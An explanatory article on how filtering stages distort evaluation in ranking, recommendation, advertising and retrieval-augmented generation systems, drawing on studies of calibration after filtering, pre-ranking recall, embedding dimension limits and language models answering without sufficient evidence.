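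For two measurements that follow a bell-curve pattern together, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation between the early score and the outcome over all items, r′ is the same correlation among survivors, and u is the spread of the early score among survivors divided by its spread over all items. If an early stage passes on the top 3%, u is about 0.35, and a correlation of 0.6 over all items falls to 0.25 among survivors. A team that saw only the 0.25 might decide to replace the early model, even though it sorted the full collection well. For the same reason, comparing the early and later models on survivors is biased against the early one.

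Medical software can have a similar problem once it is in use. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studied models that warn doctors when a laboratory test has a predictable result and is probably unnecessary. If doctors follow the advice, they skip the tests whose results are easiest for the model to predict, so results exist only for the harder cases. In simulations with Stanford hospital data, the AUC calculated from those results was up to 20% below the true value. A hospital might conclude that the model had got worse and withdraw it, even though the AUC fell because doctors were using the model as intended.

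The direction of the error depends on which cases keep their labels. In another simulation, Corbin and colleagues used a model with a true sensitivity of 0.75. Its measured sensitivity was 0.63 when harder cases were more likely to have labels and 0.85 when easier cases were.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrected both errors. It weights each labelled case by one over its chance of having a label, so a case with a 1 in 20 chance counts 20 times. For this to work, the team has to know those chances, and none of them can be zero. In the laboratory simulation, the researchers ensured this by withholding a small share of the warnings at random, so that doctors would still order some of the predictable tests. Random audits of screened-out items similarly give those items a known chance of being labelled.

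### A score that becomes wrong after filtering

Testing a model on every item, including those a later filter will remove, avoids these problems but can create another. The model may be accurate over the full collection but wrong about the items that remain when the system uses its score. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found this in Microsoft's search advertising, where a model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. A filter then removes some advertisements, and the rest enter an auction that uses the scores to apply a quality threshold and help rank the bids.

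A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 60% of advertisements scored 0.6 should be relevant. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a model's scores are from being calibrated. The researchers group items with similar scores and take the absolute difference between each group's average score and its share of relevant items. They then average these differences, weighting each group by its number of items. The study reports the result in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

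The labels are unusually complete. They record whether an advertisement fits the search by fixed criteria, not whether a user clicked on it. The researchers could therefore also label advertisements that the filter removed, which nobody had a chance to click.

Straight from the model, the scores had a calibration error of 156 basis points in one region and 185 in the other. After filtering, the errors were 784 and 809, although the model had not changed. To find the cause, Somani and colleagues split the average error among survivors into three parts. For a single item, the error is Y − S, where S is the score and Y is 1 if the advertisement is relevant and 0 if not. For each bin b, p_b is its share of all items and r_b is their average error. Among survivors, q_b is the bin's share and t_b is the average error. Then:

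Average error among survivors = E + C + W

- E = Σ p_b × r_b is the *inherited error*, which the scores already had before filtering.
- C = Σ (q_b − p_b) × r_b is the *composition shift*. The filter changes how many items fall into each bin, so errors that were already there count for more or less.
- W = Σ q_b × (t_b − r_b) is the *residual shift*. Among items with similar scores, the filter keeps those that are more or less relevant than the rest.

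The table gives the results in percentage points. A negative number means the scores were too high. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Region | Inherited error E | Composition shift C | Residual shift W | Average error after filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

Nearly all of the error came from the residual shift. Among advertisements with similar scores, those that survived the filter were less likely to be relevant than the group as a whole. Survivors can also be more likely to be relevant. In an example from Somani and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 candidates with a score of about 0.10 are relevant, so the score is calibrated. If a filter keeps 200 of the candidates and 40 of those are relevant, the true rate among survivors is 20%, twice the predicted rate.

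Selection does not always have this effect. A calibrated score stays calibrated if the filter uses only that score, as with a threshold or a fixed number of top results, or if it adds only random choice. It also stays calibrated if the filter uses the same information as the model and the score already reflects everything that information can predict about the outcome. More generally, the score stays calibrated if, among items with the same score, those that survive are as likely to be relevant as those that don't. Even so, a strict threshold on a calibrated score may discard most of the relevant items and leave the survivors' scores perfectly calibrated.

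Tests on public data support this explanation. Somani and colleagues trained models to predict clicks, then simulated filters that kept 10% of the items. When the filter and the click model used the same information, the average error shifted by 39 to 81 basis points. When the filter had additional information, the shift grew to 680 to 770 basis points on advertising data from the company Criteo, but stayed between 38 and 88 on a set of video recommendations. Additional information therefore does not always cause a large shift.

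To fix this, the researchers recalibrated the scores at the point where the auction uses them. They fitted a curve to about 500,000 labelled advertisements that had passed the filter in an earlier week. The curve converts each score into a corrected one without reversing the order of any two. They then tried it for 20 days on 5% of searches in the two regions. Calibration error before the auction fell from 784 to 314 basis points in one region and from 809 to 234 in the other.

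With more accurate scores, the auction's quality threshold removed more of the irrelevant advertisements. Ad coverage fell by 3.1% and 9.2%, the click rate rose by 1.0% and 2.0%, and quick returns to the search page, a sign of dissatisfaction, became less frequent. Revenue did not change significantly. The correction does not restore relevant advertisements that the filter had already removed. It also changes which advertisements win, so Somani and colleagues advise refitting it regularly and rechecking calibration at every later stage.

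## What do search, recommendation and advertising systems lose before the final ranking?

Most search, recommendation and advertising systems learn from clicks, purchases and viewing times. Unlike Microsoft's relevance labels, these data exist only for items that users were shown. This affects the early stages most, because they score thousands or millions of items that no user will see.

### From the catalogue to the screen

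When someone opens the short-video app Kuaishou, the system chooses up to six videos at a time from around 100 million. *RecFlow* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six stages, which pass on 8,000, 3,000, 500, 120, 10 and 6 videos. Other companies usually describe four stages: matching (also called retrieval), pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking. The table fits Kuaishou's stages into these four and adds the home page of the social network Weibo, as described in *Both Supply and Precision* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

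| Stage | Typical model | Items left at Kuaishou | Items left at Weibo |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Matching | Two-tower model with a fast search for similar items | 8,000 | Tens of thousands |
| Pre-ranking | Small model with few features | 3,000, then 500 | Thousands |
| Ranking | Large model that compares each item with the user's history | 120 | Hundreds |
| Re-ranking | Model that arranges the list for variety and business aims | 10, then 6 | Tens |

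Matching at Kuaishou keeps about one video in 12,500, and the large ranking model scores only 500 videos per request.

### What a two-tower model can and cannot use

A *two-tower model* can search a huge collection because it processes the user and the item separately. One network, the user tower, turns what the system knows about the user into a list of numbers, z_u. A second network turns each item into a list of the same length, z_i. The score is their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

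s(u, i) = z_u · z_i

*The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) explains that the system can compute the item lists in advance. When a request arrives, it runs only the user tower, then uses approximate nearest-neighbour search to find high-scoring items without calculating every score.

A two-tower model saves a lot of time even with a few thousand candidates. *A Learnable Fully Interacted Two-Tower Model for Pre-Ranking System* (2025) compares its running time with that of a model that processes user and item together. If one run of a network takes time N, and fetching and multiplying one stored list takes time M, the two-tower model scores k candidates in about N + kM, while the other model needs kN. If N were a millisecond and M a microsecond, scoring 8,000 candidates one after another would take 9 milliseconds with the two-tower model and 8 seconds with the other.

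In a two-tower model, the user tower has to summarise the user without information about the item being scored. Suppose someone has watched 45 football videos and 5 baking videos, and the tower averages them. If two videos on the same topic have a similarity of 1 and videos on different topics have a similarity of 0, a new football video scores 0.9 and a new baking video 0.1. A ranking model can compare the baking video with each of the 50 watched videos and give more weight to the five that resemble it, but thousands of football videos may already have pushed it below the cutoff. Neither tower can use facts that depend on both the user and the item, such as how often this user has bought from this seller. *PI2I* (2026) also describes the lack of interaction between user and item features during training as a limit on these models.

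In *Rethinking Large-scale Pre-ranking System*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared pre-ranking models for advertising at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The top 50 ads chosen by a dot-product model included 52% of the ads that users had been shown. The top 50 chosen by COLD, a small model that lets user and item features interact, included 81%, but the dot-product model could handle nearly six times as many requests per second.

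### How training repeats earlier exclusions

*Sample selection bias* arises when a model learns from one group of items but has to score another. At Kuaishou, the cascade starts with 8,000 candidate videos and shows the user at most six. The log records the user's responses only to the videos shown. The next pre-ranker trained on this log has to score thousands of candidates for every request, most of them unlike the videos it learned from.

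The screening model will score some videos much too low. The system then drops those videos, so viewers can't respond to them and the next day's log contains no evidence that the scores were wrong. If the only baking videos that get through are poor ones, the model learns that baking videos do badly and passes on fewer of them, making it even less likely that viewers will see the good ones and that their responses will correct the error.

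Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch as a difference between two probabilities. The model learns P(y | x, shown), the probability of a response y to an item with features x, given that the system showed the item. The system then treats this as P(y | x), the probability of that response for any candidate. The two can differ widely for items the system rarely shows.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, retrained its ad-retrieval models every day. *An Empirical Study of Selection Bias in Pinterest Ads Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compared the ads used for training, which had survived the earlier stages, with the millions that the models had to score. The two groups differed markedly in important features and in the ranking model's predictions, but the study did not track how these differences changed over successive rounds of training. *Generative Pseudo-Labeling for Pre-Ranking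 with LLMs* (2026) describes pre-rankers that still train only on items users have seen, and proposes using a language model to estimate labels for the rest.

A simpler remedy is to treat every unshown item as unwanted. In *Full Stage Learning to Rank*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that this mixes irrelevant items with good ones that a later stage happened to remove. To see how users would respond, they took videos from five stages of Kuaishou's cascade and showed them to the users concerned, bypassing the remaining stages.

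Users clicked on 29% of the videos from the first stage, 33% from the second, 34% from the third, 49% from the fourth and 56% from the last. The cascade was sorting videos by appeal, but those from the first stage still got more than half as many clicks as those from the last. At a click rate of 29%, 3,000 dropped candidates would include about 870 that the user would have clicked on, but only ten places are available, so most of these losses are unavoidable. The harmful losses are videos that the user would have liked better than those on the screen, and these can't be counted from average click rates.

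### A dataset of dropped videos

Most public recommendation datasets contain only items that users saw. RecFlow also includes samples of the videos that Kuaishou's system dropped at each stage. It covers 42,000 users over 37 days in early 2024, with 38 million records of videos shown and 1.9 billion records sampled from the stages. Nearly 89% of its 82 million videos never reached any of these users. The share would be at least this high if the researchers had stored every dropped video, because they kept only 10, and later 40, of those that each of the two pre-ranking steps dropped per request.

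Liu and colleagues used the data to train a model for the step that cuts 3,000 videos to 500. They first trained it only on videos shown to users, then added dropped or unselected videos as negative examples. For each version, they measured AUC, which is how well the model separated liked from disliked videos among those shown. They also measured recall, which is how many of the videos that users responded well to were in the model's top 100 when it also had to rank many unshown videos.

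| Negative examples added | AUC on shown videos | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.718 | 27.1% |
| Ten dropped at this step | 0.633 | 39.2% |
| Ten dropped by the ranking model | 0.618 | 45.4% |
| Ten from the ranking model's top results | 0.623 | 29.0% |
| Ten of every available kind | 0.563 | 45.5% |

The version with the worst AUC had the best recall, so a team that chose by AUC would have rejected the version best suited to the job. AUC on shown videos measures how well a model makes fine distinctions between videos that have already passed every stage, whereas this model has to find good videos among thousands of weaker ones. Song and colleagues found the same conflict at JD.com. Training COLD only on ads that users had seen raised its AUC slightly, from 0.611 to 0.627, but reduced its recall in the top 50 from 81% to 66%.

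These recall figures have a bias like that of pooling in search evaluation. RecFlow records the response to every unshown video as zero, so a new model's recall depends partly on how well it reproduces the old cascade's choices. The fourth row of the table shows a possible sign of this problem, since adding the ranking model's top results as negatives barely improved recall. Liu and colleagues suspect that users would have liked many of those videos.

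### When the stages disagree

An early stage can rank well by its own measure and still drop items the final ranker would have chosen. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage*, give an example from advertising, where the system ranks ads by bid multiplied by predicted click rate.

| Ad | Bid | Pre-ranker's click rate | Pre-ranker's score | Ranker's click rate | Ranker's score |
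|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both models predict that C is the most likely to get a click and A the least. But multiplying each model's predictions by the bids puts the ads in opposite orders. If the pre-ranker could send only two ads to the ranker, it would drop C, which the ranker puts first.

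Gu and colleagues measure such losses with the *Ranking Consistency Score* (RCS). For each request r, let K_r be the ads that the ranker would choose if it scored every candidate itself, and C_r the ads that the pre-ranker passes on. Then, over a set R of requests:

RCS = (1/|R|) × Σ |K_r ∩ C_r| / |K_r|

If the ranker would choose five ads and the pre-ranker keeps four of them, stage recall for that request is 80%, with the ranker's choices as the target items. Stage recall rises when the pre-ranker keeps more ads. To calculate it, the ranker also has to score the ads that the pre-ranker drops, which is too slow for live use. Alibaba therefore sent copies of requests to a simulator with no time limit.

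Alibaba's pre-ranker kept 87.3% of the ads that the ranker would have chosen when ads were ranked by predicted click rate alone, but only 64.1% when they were ranked by the full score, which includes bids. More than a third of the ranker's choices on the full score therefore never reached it. Bids contributed to the difference because the ranker used bids that the system had adjusted, while the pre-ranker used the advertisers' original bids.

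The disagreement was worse on ads that users had not seen. The two models' predicted click rates had similar distributions among shown ads, but very different ones across all the candidates, most of which were unshown. The researchers based this comparison on plots of the predictions and did not calculate a separate RCS for shown and unshown ads. But a change in training supports their explanation. When they trained the pre-ranker to copy the ranker's predictions, including those for unshown ads, the calibration error between the two models fell from 0.31 to 0.03 and the RCS rose to 79.7%.

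The value of a high RCS depends on how well the ranker chooses, and Zheng and colleagues show how a flawed ranker complicates the early stage's task. Suppose an early stage must send three of four videos to a final stage, which shows the user one. The user would enjoy A and B, hardly care for C and dislike D, but the final stage ranks them C, B, A, D. An early stage that followed the user's taste perfectly would send A, B and C, and the user would get C. If it sent D instead of C, the user would get B, which they would enjoy more.

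Zheng and colleagues train early stages to predict both what the user will like and what later stages will keep. But a good video that the ranker underrates may then be dropped even earlier. Gu and colleagues also warn that closer agreement between stages may favour items that users already see often, and recommend deliberately trying out others.

Using the same scoring formula in the pre-ranker and the ranker does not remove the disagreement between them. *UniRec*, published in September 2026, tested this on 10,000 requests at Kuaishou. The researchers fixed the ranker's formula for combining predicted clicks, likes and long views, then varied the weights in the pre-ranker's formula. The weights that gave the closest agreement differed from the ranker's. The two stages handle different candidates, and their predictions differ in quality, so the same formula can produce different orders.

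Other measures of disagreement compare whole rankings. Weibo's *Reverse Rate* is the share of item pairs that the two stages put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones, and Weibo's existing system had a rate of 0.44. *Kendall's τ*, which UniRec reports, makes the same comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, τ = 1 − 2 × Reverse Rate, so Weibo's figure corresponds to about 0.12. Gao and colleagues calculate the rate only on items that passed pre-ranking, leaving out every item it dropped. This range restriction can make the stages seem to disagree more than they do over all candidates.

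### Offline gains and live gains

An offline test scores a new model on stored data. A live A/B test uses the new model for randomly chosen users or requests and compares its results with the existing system's. Pinterest's study shows how far the results of the two tests can diverge. Wang and colleagues took a daily sample of 100,000 requests, with 6,000 randomly chosen eligible ads for each. Users had not seen most of these ads, so the researchers used the ranking model's predictions as substitute labels. In one version, they kept only the clearly high or low predictions and turned them into yes-or-no labels.

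The table compares this approach with training on ads that had won an auction and reached users. Long clicks last at least 30 seconds.

| Training data for the retrieval model | Offline AUC | Ads shown, live | Long-click rate, live |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing production model | 0.895 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Clicks on shown ads | 0.895 | +0.95% | −12.66% |
| Ranker's predictions for shown ads | 0.896 | −3.26% | +5.97% |
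| Ranker's predictions for random ads | 0.841 | +0.45% | −4.80% |
| Clear predictions for random ads | 0.844 | +0.92% | +5.07% |

The offline test used only ads that had won an auction. It rated the second and third models almost equal, although one cut the live long-click rate by an eighth and the other raised it. It also rated the last model well below the production model, even though the last model did better with real users. Random ads alone did not solve the problem, since most were poor matches and gave the model few good examples to learn from. With the last model, long clicks rose by 8.88% on ads meant to lead to a purchase or similar action, but fell by 3.07% on ads meant to bring visitors to a website.

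Gao and colleagues improved Weibo's pre-ranker in three steps. They first trained it to imitate the ranking model. They then added negative examples from every stage, including 0.5% of the items pre-ranking had dropped and 0.1% of those matching had never selected. Finally, they gave more weight to the hardest negatives. Offline and live tests differed on which change mattered most.

Offline, recall in the top 100 rose from 29.5% to 35.0%, and nearly two-thirds of that gain came from imitating the ranker. In a one-week live test with 1% of traffic for each model, average watch time rose by 2.57%. The added negatives contributed 2.12%, and imitation only 0.28%. In this case the Reverse Rate predicted the live result better than recall did, since most of its improvement also came from the added negatives.

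Alibaba's RCS also matched the order of live results. Gu and colleagues tested five pre-rankers with scores from 60.4% to 79.7%, and those with higher scores had higher live click rates, ranging from 2.0% below the existing system to 6.7% above it. The best one also raised revenue per thousand ads shown by 5.5%. Five models from one company are limited evidence, but the score does count ads that the pre-ranker dropped.

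In a 30-day live test at JD.com, the best model trained on samples from all stages raised the click rate by 4.7% over the dot-product model. Its design was also more elaborate, so the gain can't be attributed to the training data alone. Zheng and colleagues' method had a much smaller effect at Kuaishou, where it raised time spent in the app by 0.12% in a six-day test with more than 20 million users. The method was competing with several strong retrieval methods already in use.

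Recent evaluations still rely partly on shown items. UniRec measures both pre-ranking and ranking quality with NDCG, a score that rewards placing the best items near the top, and calculates it only over videos that users saw. The researchers did this to focus on candidates with observed feedback and to avoid treating unseen videos as unwanted. But the pre-ranker's score then depends on how it orders a handful of videos, and does not change with the number of good videos it drops.

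UniRec partly makes up for this by also reporting how many of the ranker's top ten videos are in the pre-ranker's top 50. It scored 99.3% and the best rival method scored 99.1%, both too close to 100% for this measure to distinguish them well. In a live test on 5% of traffic, total watch time was 0.675% higher in the ninth week. This is good evidence that users preferred the new system's selections, but a video that both systems drop has no effect on the comparison.

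## How does a failed retrieval become a confident wrong answer?

When a RAG system drops the passage that contains the answer, the language model still gets a prompt full of text and usually writes an answer from it, which may be false but look just like a correct one. A recommender that drops a good video, by contrast, shows the user another one that is perhaps slightly worse.

### The steps between a question and its answer

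*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" Answering it takes two facts: one passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. A third passage mentions an award the film won in 2019, which is on topic but doesn't help answer the question.

Suppose the collection has a long article about the film and another about Bong. The table shows how a typical system could lose the birth year at each step of the RAG sequence described earlier. An *embedding*, or vector, is the list of numbers that represents a question or a passage, and k is the number of passages that the search fetches.

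| Step | How it can lose the birth year |
|---|---|
| Chunking (splitting documents) | "He was born in 1969" ends up in a different passage from Bong's name |
| Embedding | The question names the film and not Bong, so its numbers are closer to those of passages about the film |
| Top-k search | Passages about the film take all k places |
| Reranking | On its own, a passage about Bong's childhood does not seem to answer a question about a film |
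| Truncation | The system cuts text to fit a length limit, and the year comes after the cut |
| Generation | The model overlooks the year, or gives 2019 instead |

An *agent*, a language model that can run several searches, can try again after a failed retrieval. Once it has read that Bong directed the film, it can search for his date of birth. But it will do so only if it detects that the first search left something out, and the search does not flag the omission.

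Top-k search sorts passages by similarity and returns the first k, however low their scores. As Chen, Hua and Xiao point out, it has no equivalent of the miss that a web cache reports when it does not have a page. If k is 5 and the birth year is in the passage ranked sixth, the system returns the five passages ranked above it. It also returns five if the birth year is not in the collection at all.

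Setting a minimum relevance score would catch some failed retrievals, but a passage can be highly relevant without containing the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao tested a crude measure of relevance, the number of words a question shares with a passage, on the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. It distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99.3% of pairs, but from unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage in only 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

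### Why search can miss an easy document

Most embedding search, like the two-tower recommenders described earlier, uses one vector for each document and one for the question. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a system can return every combination of documents a user might need.

With only two dimensions, a search cannot return every possible pair of documents. In a simple example, documents and queries are points on a circle, and the search returns the two documents nearest the query. If documents A, B, C and D lie around the circle in that order, some queries return A and B and others return B and C, but none can return A and C, because B or D is always nearer than one of them. With 46 documents, only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs are neighbours, and the search can never return the others.

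More dimensions make more combinations possible. Weller and colleagues proved a lower limit on how many a system needs. Suppose there are n documents, and for every set of k documents there has to be a query that scores all k at least 2γ above the rest. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy:

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Every set needs its own query vector, and the proof shows that the vectors for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart. A space with fewer dimensions can hold fewer vectors that far apart. For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the formula gives at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

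The researchers then turned the problem into a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, and exactly two documents are correct. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair in that group.

Embedding models did very badly on this seemingly trivial task. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the share of correct documents that each system ranked in its top 100. The share was about 10% for Google's Gemini Embeddings and 19% for Promptriever, the best of the single-vector models. ModernColBERT, which stores a small vector for every token, reached 65%, and the word-matching method BM25 reached nearly 90%.

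Weller and colleagues tested a smaller version of the dataset with only 46 documents. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all the documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. BM25, which matches words, did well on the full dataset, but word matching is not a general solution. When the researchers replaced the liked things with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most embedding models.

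### Is the number of dimensions to blame?

Later work suggests that a shortage of dimensions explains little of the failure on LIMIT, as Weller and colleagues' own results had already suggested. When they adjusted the vectors directly, using the correct answers and no language model, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. The embedding models still failed at their full size of between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

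The mathematics is also less restrictive than it first appears. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k documents, so five are enough for any pair. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the required number depends on k and not on the size of the collection, as long as no minimum gap between scores is required.

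The result is of little practical use, however, without a margin between relevant and irrelevant documents. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated the margin that the construction with 2k + 1 dimensions guarantees. For pairs from 50,000 documents, it is about 10⁻²⁰, far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary stored vectors. But they also proved that nearly the best possible margin for n documents needs only about k × log n dimensions, up to a constant factor. For small k, going from a million documents to a billion raises that requirement by only about half. Some sets can't be retrieved with a fixed number of dimensions, but mainly when the sets are very large or the margin has to be wide.

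Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested whether the query vectors were the problem. Across 20 datasets, including LIMIT, they kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to find, for each query, a vector that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The vectors that real models produced for the same queries rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%. The test is strict because it counts only the top two results for a query with two relevant documents. The models' recall rose when the researchers allowed 100 results, but it stayed below what the document vectors could support.

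Extra training did not close the gap. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, a fine-tuned model found 98% of the relevant documents for the queries it had trained on and 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, the same model learned the training queries perfectly but found 7% of the right documents for new queries, although all of those documents had appeared in training. A fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues tried only one training method, so a better one might help single-vector models more.

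Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed a family of tasks in which single-vector embeddings must grow exponentially to rank every relevant document first, while multi-vector embeddings grow only polynomially. In ordinary use, though, a missed document is more likely to result from a poor query vector than from an embedding that is too small. Misses may also be systematic. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that search models have blind spots for particular people, places and things, and that small classifiers can predict these blind spots.

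### How much better retrieval improves the answer

To measure how much a search failure affects the answer, researchers have to vary the search system and keep the language model fixed. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built for this, with 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Annotators checked which documents contained the evidence for each question, about six on average. An agent could search any number of times, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of the top five documents.

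The table compares two search methods, BM25 and the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For the row marked "none", the researchers skipped the search and put all the labelled documents into the prompt.

| Language model | Search method | Evidence documents found | Searches per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 16.4% | 10.4 | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 36.9% | 8.7 | 35.4% |
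| GPT-4.1 | None | All supplied | 0 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 61.7% | 23.2 | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 79.0% | 21.7 | 70.1% |

These scores are from August 2025, and newer versions have since replaced both language models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison between rows stays useful for longer. GPT-4.1 gave more than twice as many correct answers with a better search method, and it answered nearly every question correctly when it had the right documents.

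Replacing one stage's output with the correct output in this way is called *oracle substitution*. GPT-4.1 scored 58 percentage points lower with the better search method than with perfect evidence. The search method was not responsible for the whole gap, since GPT-5 used the same method and found more than twice as much of the evidence, by searching more often and presumably by writing better queries. The 93.5% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had removed questions for which they could not find complete evidence. The test doesn't show which search in an agent's long record went wrong.

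Truncation caused some of the loss. The documents averaged more than 5,000 words, and for 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. In such cases the search had found the right document, but the model had not received the part containing the answer.

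The agents also stated how confident they were. GPT-4.1 with BM25 had a calibration error of 69%. Since only 15% of its answers were correct, that error must have come mostly from wrong answers given with high confidence. GPT-5 with the better search method had a calibration error of 9%.

### Do models recognise missing evidence?

A failed retrieval would do less harm if the model declined to answer whenever the evidence was missing. To study this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates relevance from sufficiency. A context is *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so anyone can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. A text saying that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to answer which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient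 if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Human annotators applied this definition to 115 difficult questions and their documents. They judged the documents sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The table shows how often four models from 2024 answered wrongly or declined to answer.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient documents | Wrong, insufficient documents | Declined, insufficient documents |
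|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

The models often declined to answer questions when the documents were insufficient, but three of the four still answered more than a third of those questions incorrectly.

Adding documents can make a model less likely to decline. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports from the same research that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. But Joren and colleagues measured the first rate over a whole dataset and the second only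 on questions where the documents fell short. Those questions may be harder, so the insufficient documents may not have caused the whole increase.

In Joren and colleagues' larger tests, the leading models also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the documents were insufficient. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes they guessed correctly between two options. This is good for users but hides retrieval failures from the team. If a model learned in training that Bong was born in 1969, its answer counts as a success even though the search missed the passage. The same search may then fail on a private company document that wasn't in the model's training data.

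Models often answer without sufficient evidence even when explicitly told to decline. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents did not contain the answer, then tested each on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. On average, the models still answered 63.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence, ranging from 40.0% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 99.3% for a model with 135 million parameters. Larger models weren't always better. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of these questions, while Qwen3-14B answered 40.7%. Some of the more cautious models also declined to answer questions that had sufficient evidence, up to 29.7% of them. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

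Training a model to decline can make it decline less often and give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions and changed the answer to "I don't know" for a fifth of them. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the training reduced the model's rate of declining from 11.8% to about 2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%.

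### Checking the evidence before answering

If the model that writes the answer can't be relied on to spot a gap, a separate check can look for one first. Chen, Hua and Xiao built such a check, called RINSE, from three small models. Each looks for a different kind of gap:

- The first splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for a match for each in the passages. If the passages cover *Parasite* and its director but nothing about a birth, this score is low.
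- The second looks for any stretch of text that a question-answering model prefers to the option "no answer".
- The third has a small language model process the five most relevant passages together. It then measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient evidence produced in training. This helps when no single passage contains the whole answer.

RINSE adds the three scores after putting them on a common scale:

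s = Σ (h − c − μ) / σ

For each model, h is the raw score and c is a correction for the number of passages, since more passages tend to raise the score. μ and σ are the average and spread of the corrected scores in the training data. A higher total means the evidence is more likely to be sufficient.

The researchers tested RINSE on pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and counted how often it scored the sufficient one higher. Guessing would give 50%. Across six datasets, RINSE was right in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method. Prompting GPT-6 Luna, a much larger model, to judge whether the evidence was sufficient gave 78.4%. That comparison gives RINSE an advantage, because GPT-6 Luna could only output yes or no and often gave both cases the same verdict, which counted as half right. On passages from real search systems, RINSE and GPT-6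 Luna were almost level, at 81.3% and 80.0%.

The NeoQA dataset consists of invented news, so no model could have learned the answers in training. On this dataset, methods that judge the evidence by examining a generated answer were right in only 50% to 52% of pairs, while RINSE was right in 77.3%. RINSE did worst on SQuAD 2.0, where many unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones. It scored 68.4% there, compared with 79.9% for GPT-6 Luna.

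As a gate in front of the 12 open models, RINSE had a smaller effect. It cut the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but also cut the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. Ranking two versions of a similar case is easier than setting one threshold for all questions. The check is fast, though, at about 37 milliseconds per question.

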